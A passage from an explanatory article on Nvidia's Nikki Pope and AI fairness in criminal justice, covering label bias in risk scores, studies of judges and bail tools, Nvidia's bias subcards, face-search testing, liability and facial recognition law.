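Pope praised Te Hiku Media, a Maori radio station in New Zealand, as a model of how to do better. With the support of community elders, the station recorded people telling stories and reading articles, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It licenses the system to others, and the revenue goes back to the community. This was what "democratization of AI" meant to her. She said it was "presumptuous" of a technology company to think it knows the solution for a community it does not belong to.

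Her argument here is about control as well as accuracy. A large company could have copied years of Maori broadcasts without asking and perhaps built an equally accurate system. The community would then have had no say in how anyone used its language and no share of the income.

### When more data does not help

Maori was missing from most speech systems because they had too few recordings of it. This is sampling bias, and more recordings can fix it because a Maori speaker can listen to each one and check the transcript. More varied faces can also improve face matching, because developers know whether two photos show the same person.

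Risk scores can also suffer from label bias, which occurs when the recorded outcome is a distorted measure of the real one. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show whom the police arrested. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime. If the police patrol one neighborhood heavily and catch half of its offenders, but catch only a quarter in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 10 percent and 5 percent. Collecting ten times as many records in the same way would make developers more confident in these rates without correcting the error.

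A tool trained on these records would rate people in the heavily patrolled neighborhood as twice as dangerous. It could still pass Northpointe's test, because people with the same score would later be arrested at the same rate. ProPublica's test could not reliably detect the problem either, since it also counted arrests.

How well arrest records reflect offending depends on the crime. Surveys have found that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police have arrested Black people for drug offenses far more often. Arrest records are probably a better guide to serious violence, which victims often report. In Broward County, some of the recorded gap in reoffending may have been real and some may have come from policing, but ProPublica's data cannot separate the two.

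*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the mismatch between what COMPAS measures and what courts want to predict "is not a normative point; it is a factual one." If so, correcting the mismatch would make the tool better at predicting crime, even if it became worse at predicting arrests. The problem extends beyond COMPAS. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* warns that many of its concerns apply to any statistical model that learns from existing criminal justice data.

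Leaving race out of the data does not solve this, because other facts, such as prior arrests, can stand in for it. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* tested a machine learning model on bail cases in New York City. Courts there assign judges roughly at random, and some judges release far more people than others, so the study could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Although the model did not use race, its recommended release rate was 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants who were just as likely to miss court or be arrested again.

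Pope's advice about representative data is therefore good for face and voice recognition but incomplete for bail risk scores, whose developers also need a better outcome to predict. They could predict missed court dates, which depend less than arrests do on where the police patrol.

### Are judges fairer without the tools?

A biased tool can still be an improvement if judges are more biased without it. Judges see many of the same arrest records and may give them more weight than the tool does.

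New York City's official tool predicts whether defendants will return to court. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or other conditions for 87 percent of Black people, 88 percent of Hispanic people and 85 percent of white people. In violent felony cases, judges followed that recommendation for only 26 percent of Black defendants, compared with 43 percent of white defendants. The report linked the difference to judges' tendency to put too much weight on criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool already considers.

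Violent felonies vary a great deal, so the judges may have had relevant details that the tool lacked. Similar recommendation rates do not prove that the tool treats equally risky people equally, which is the standard the other New York study applied to its own model. But in these cases, most of the racial gap arose after the tool made its recommendation.

That suggests the gap would shrink if judges followed such tools more often. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found this pattern when they compared judges in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*. Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, with smaller racial disparities in detention and no difference in reoffending. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg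 and colleagues showed that simple models could outperform New York judges at predicting missed court dates while reducing jailing and racial disparities.

But real judges often ignore the tools. In a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, giving judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but the effect was gone within two months. If judges disregard a tool, it will do little to increase or reduce racial disparities.

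Advice can also affect groups differently when people do use it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effects differed by race among high-risk defendants. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research in which an AI tool shortened jail terms by almost a month on average, but racial bias persisted.

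The most encouraging long-term evidence comes from the federal courts. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, analyzed 653,643 cases in which officers advised judges whether to detain someone before trial. In 2004, officers were 68 percent more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones. By 2024 the difference was 17 percent. The gap grew slightly until October 2011, when officers began completing a risk assessment before most hearings. It then dropped and kept falling until 2014.

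This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change in the federal system around 2011 could have contributed. Lowenkamp also helped design the tool. Federal detention became more common over the period, and the ratio between two groups' detention rates shrinks automatically as both approach 100 percent. The study adjusted for the detention rate and got similar results. It also cites a 2024 review of 21 studies, which concluded that risk tools "can contribute to reductions in disparities" but called for more rigorous research.

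Kentucky is the main counterexample. A risk tool the state adopted as a bail reform increased racial disparities in pretrial release, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Geography may explain the increase. Before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than urban and suburban defendants, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, and rural Kentucky is overwhelmingly white. If rural judges became more lenient, white defendants would benefit most, even if every judge treated both races alike. Megan Stevenson, whose study of Kentucky was on the reading list for Pope's symposium, found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for these regional trends.

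## Fairness testing, disclosure and human accountability

Researchers measured the racial disparities in Broward County and Kentucky only after judges had been using risk scores for years. At Nvidia, Pope has tried to find such problems before a product goes on sale and to get developers to disclose what they know. Her proposals cover AI products in general, and she is not known to have written a version for police or courts.

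### Testing before release

Nvidia employees from underrepresented groups can volunteer for a "community resource group" that tries out new products such as chatbots and image generators. When they find unintended bias, engineers correct it, according to the Kellogg School of Management.

Volunteers are good at finding failures that engineers didn't think to test for. If a speech system can't understand a particular accent, one person with that accent will notice within minutes. Rare errors are much harder to catch this way. If a face-matching program makes one error in every 100,000 comparisons, volunteers who make 1,000 comparisons have a 99 percent chance of seeing no errors.

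In her NVIDIA article on trustworthy AI, Pope also recommended synthetic (software-generated) data for self-driving cars, whose training footage may include too few accidents or storms. Synthetic faces could fill similar gaps in a face dataset, but a generator trained on distorted arrest records would reproduce the distortion, so its output would not help a risk score.

Pope told Techopedia she would like shared benchmarks for measuring an AI's performance, and a certification framework that tells customers when a product has met minimum standards. She also favored red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave before its release. An undated Nvidia AI Product Agreement is at odds with shared benchmarks, because it forbids customers from publishing performance results for Nvidia's AI products without written permission.

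### What a bias subcard contains

A model card is a document describing how an AI model was built, what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and wanted it to include results for different demographic groups. Nvidia's version, Model Card++, adds four "subcards" on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. Nvidia's post *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, which the company lists among Pope's, stresses the importance of disclosing "performance metrics for different demographic groups."

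The bias subcard for Nvidia's PeopleNet, a program that detects people in images without identifying them, has no such metrics. It has two fields. One is for "participation considerations from adversely impacted groups" in design and testing, and Nvidia's whole answer is "Gender, Skin Color." The other is for measures against unwanted bias, where Nvidia says it built a dataset with video of people of different skin colors in different places.

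A buyer can't learn from the subcard who took part in the testing or how often PeopleNet fails to detect people in each group. Developers could truthfully fill it in with the same words for a model that misses 2 percent of people whatever their skin color and for one that misses 2 percent of light-skinned people and 10 percent of dark-skinned people.

The subcard for NVIDIA's *PeopleSemSegnet* adds race and age to the list and describes how the company filmed in different urban areas at different times of day. On the subcard for NVIDIA's large language model *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, the answer to both questions is "None." Some newer subcards have fields for a bias metric and for the characteristic with the biggest difference in performance, but developers fill in the metric only if they have measured one.

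Companies can report a model's error rates separately for different demographic groups. For *Face Detection*, Google measured how often its model misses faces, broken down by perceived gender, age and skin tone, and it offers the raw results for download.

*Active Speaker Detection*, released in March 2026, is the Nvidia model card most relevant to a police search. It covers AdaFace, a model by outside developers that converts faces into templates. Nvidia offers it for uses such as video dubbing and searching media libraries, not for policing. The company warns that accuracy may vary with ethnicity, age and gender, but gives only overall scores, which range from 91 to 99.7 percent on five benchmarks. It tells users to run their own fairness tests and to have a person review high-stakes decisions.

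Even the best of these scores would be a poor guide to accuracy in a police search. It comes from a standard test of 6,000 pairs of photos, half of which show two different people. A program could judge all 3,000 of those pairs correctly and still have a false match rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, which would produce about 1,000 wrong matches in a search of a million photos.

Nvidia has since built a tool that writes model cards automatically from a model's code and documentation. In Nvidia's tests, it filled in 91 percent of the fields, and 76 percent of its answers were correct. Without the documentation, it filled in 61 percent of the fields, and accuracy on a stricter measure was 28 percent. The tool marks gaps as "not found," which helps reviewers, but it can't supply error rates that nobody has measured.

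### What a test of police searches might look like

Pope told Techopedia that the amount of testing should depend on the risk, so a system that recommends films needs less than one that recommends medical procedures. She has not applied this to policing, but a face search can lead to someone being jailed, so by her reasoning it would be among the systems that need the most testing.

A realistic test would cover the examiner and the photo lineup as well as the software, since all three contributed to the arrests in Detroit. The testers would use dark and blurry stills and report results for combinations such as older Black women, because a system can do well on women overall and on Black people overall but badly on Black women. In many of the test searches, the culprit's photo should be missing from the database, so that the correct result is no name.

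Someone also has to choose a pass mark. Suppose a state decides that no more than 1 in 100 of those searches may end with a wrong name going to a detective, and that each group must meet this standard separately. If the testers run 300 searches for a group without a wrong name, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten groups would take 3,000 searches, which a government laboratory could manage.

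Software alone would struggle to pass, because with a million photos in the database it would have to make no more than about one false match in 100 million comparisons. A setting that strict would miss many guilty people when the images are poor, so police would probably accept weaker matches and rely on the examiner to reject the wrong ones.

### Who answers for a mistake

"It may be a machine, but people built it," Pope told Kellogg. On Tech'ed Up, she compared AI to a toaster, where you turn the dial if it burns the toast. She also said it was "incumbent upon us in the industry" to prevent harmful uses such as voice-cloning scams. She told Techopedia that AI is a product that should meet the safety rules for its category and is already subject to laws on product liability, privacy and discrimination.

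She was less definite about who should pay for harm. Her example was a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual assault. She asked whether the company that deployed the chatbot or the person who typed the prompt would be liable, and left the question open. She did not mention a third possibility, the developer of the underlying model.

None of this is directly about police or judges. Pope is not known to have said directly that they should have to answer for decisions they make with AI. That idea is partly an inference from these remarks and from her complaint, about *Connick v. Thompson*, that prosecutors escape the consequences of misconduct. Podchaser's description of the Deloitte podcast episode *Multi-lens technology ethics with NVIDIA’s Nikki Pope* (2021) mentions AI ethics in different industries but not criminal justice. Roy Austin, a former Justice Department civil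 rights official, came closer to the idea in an interview with the Center for Justice Innovation, where he said that people decide what data goes into these systems and how the algorithms work.

The toaster comparison is a reason to want such a duty, because a person who sets a toaster too high ruins only their own toast, but when a detective trusts a weak match, the suspect is the one who may go to jail.

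Suppliers use contracts to pass the risk to their customers. NVIDIA (2023) capped its total liability under a language model license at five dollars and required users to cover its costs if anyone sued over products made with the models. Clearview AI (2024), which sells face searches to police, states in its terms that results are "indicative and should not be considered definitive," and does not guarantee their accuracy. A wrongly arrested person never signed these contracts and can still sue the supplier, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Individual officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

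Europe has gone further toward Pope's view of AI as a product. A directive that EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026 explicitly extends product liability to software, including AI. It covers injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so a person could not use it to claim for a wrongful arrest itself.

### Is a human in charge enough?

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept the formula secret.

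The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score if it does not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must be able to justify the sentence on other grounds. The score must also come with written warnings that, among other things, the formula is secret, the score is based on group data, and some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minorities as high risk.

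This keeps a human formally in charge, but it is hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and nobody could check that. The warnings are also of limited use, because a judge who reads that a score might be biased against minorities does not learn how large the bias might be or what to do about it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked.

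A person who can't see the formula may also be unable to correct a mistake. In WKAR's *Technology and Justice* (2021), the law professor Rebecca Wexler discussed the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole in New York after COMPAS rated him high risk. Rodríguez had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, and he found that an official had answered one of the questions about him incorrectly. He couldn't show how much the error had affected his score, because the weights were a trade secret. The parole board could have overruled the score but didn't. It released him the following year.

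Even an accurate label can mislead someone who doesn't know what it means. In Cook County, Illinois, a tool flagged some defendants as "high risk" for violence before trial, and 99 percent of them committed none, according to an article in The Appeal cited by Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice. Without that figure, a judge might reasonably assume that a "high risk" defendant is more likely than not to commit violence.

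Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90 percent of the bail judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia felony cases were often lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. This leniency may have been deliberate, since many people think the young are less to blame for their crimes, and a judge can have a good reason to override a correct prediction.

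The human check in a face search is also weak. In a 2015 study, David White and colleagues asked people to find a person in lists of similar faces chosen by passport software. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better. Putting a human in charge is therefore a safeguard only if that person has the skill, information and time to disagree with the software's results, and a reason to do so.

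### The law on police facial recognition

American states have chosen different rules:

- **Virginia** lets police use only algorithms that have scored at least 98 percent for true positives in a federal test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. Police can't use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, but a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence.
- **Washington** makes suppliers open their systems to independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. If a test finds a serious difference, the supplier must produce a plan to fix it.
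- **Maryland** limits searches to listed serious crimes and requires independent evidence before an arrest. Prosecutors must tell defendants about the search.
- **Montana** generally requires a warrant for a face search.
- **Vermont** bans police use with a few exceptions, such as cases of child sexual exploitation.

Virginia's rule comes closest to Pope's certification idea, and it shows why the choice of passing standard matters. The true positive rate ignores false matches, so software that returned every face in the database would score 100 percent. The 98 percent requirement does little to protect innocent people, who depend instead on the requirement about demographic differences and the ban on using a match as probable cause.

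The EU's AI Act regulates by risk, as Pope recommends, but also bans some uses outright. Since February 2025, it has barred police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim, stopping a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database.

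EU police may still search with a recorded image, under looser rules, but they can't use the result as the only basis for a decision that harms someone. The Act classifies these systems as high-risk, so suppliers will have to test and document them and have their compliance assessed, which amounts to a form of certification. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

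### Ban or regulate

People who want a ban argue that better accuracy would make facial recognition more dangerous, because a government could then track anyone who attends a protest or visits a clinic. Fairness testing does not address that risk. They also doubt that police will follow rules, and Detroit's record before its 2024 settlement supports that doubt.

Bans can also fail in the same way. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, but its officers later got other agencies to run searches for them, according to The Washington Post. A complete ban would also remove a way to help innocent people. Prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man, with vehicular homicide after a crash that killed his friend. He said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used Clearview to identify a passerby who had pulled Conlyn from the car. The man confirmed that Conlyn had been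 in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge. A ban that applied only to police would have allowed that search.

Live tracking in public and searching for one suspect from a still image justify different rules. The argument for banning live tracking is stronger, because it affects everyone who walks past a camera. For still-image searches, rules like Maryland's could prevent wrongful arrests like many of those already known, if courts enforce them.

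Pope has not publicly said whether police facial recognition should be banned or regulated. Her proposals for testing and certification fit regulation better than a ban. But she told Tech'ed Up that her work also covers which uses Nvidia "will and will not support or endorse," so she accepts that some uses should be off limits. She did not say whether police facial recognition is one of them.

### Nvidia as a supplier

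Nvidia had facial recognition partners before Pope arrived. AnyVision, an Israeli company, joined Nvidia's Metropolis program for "smart city" software in 2018. Biometric Update's *NVIDIA and AnyVision partner for facial recognition solution for smart cities* repeated AnyVision's claim that it could identify people in a crowd "with 99 percent accuracy." RealNetworks' SAFR joined in 2019. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds SAFR facial recognition to smart city partner program* also named Nodeflux and VisionLabs as members, and listed public safety among the program's uses. It is unclear whether any of the four is still a partner.

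Nvidia's current general terms allow police face searches wherever those searches are legal. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI terms* (2024) prohibit illegal surveillance, and the collection of biometric data without consent "where required under applicable law." A software license of May 2026 still applied these terms to customers (NVIDIA, 2026).

Some of Nvidia's other contracts are stricter. The undated AI Product Agreement bans real-time biometric identification in public areas and the processing of anyone's biometric data without consent. The consent rule would exclude almost every police face search, since suspects rarely agree to one. ServiceNow's *Restricted and Self-Hosted Usage Policy* (2025) passes on "NVIDIA Terms" that prohibit facial recognition "in public places or by law enforcement agencies." But those terms cover business software that uses Nvidia's NeMo models, which few police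 departments would choose for matching faces. Nvidia's product terms also ban emotion recognition outright, so the company is willing to forbid a use without waiting for a law against it.

The most serious criticism concerns China. In 2023 the surveillance trade publication IPVM said it had a copy of a signed $6 million contract for a system in Hainan province. According to Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance*, IPVM described facial recognition by the Chinese company Hikvision that ran on Nvidia chips and targeted Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Hikvision has said it removed any such capability in 2018. According to The Register's *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*, Nvidia said it was not participating, knew of no customer supplying the project and couldn't control used chips that other parties resell.

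That defense is reasonable for chips, and NVIDIA also acknowledges in its human rights policy that it can't vet every future use of systems that contain them. The defense is weaker for software, which NVIDIA licenses on its own terms, and for partners, which it chooses. In May 2024, NVIDIA (2024) said it takes "appropriate action" when it discovers that a customer is violating its terms, but did not specify the action.

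Microsoft faced a similar problem with AnyVision, in which it had invested. After reports that AnyVision's technology was being used to watch Palestinians in the West Bank, Microsoft commissioned an audit. The auditors found no mass surveillance program there, but confirmed that the technology was in use at border checkpoints. Microsoft sold its stake in 2020 anyway, saying that a minority investor could not oversee such a sensitive technology closely enough.
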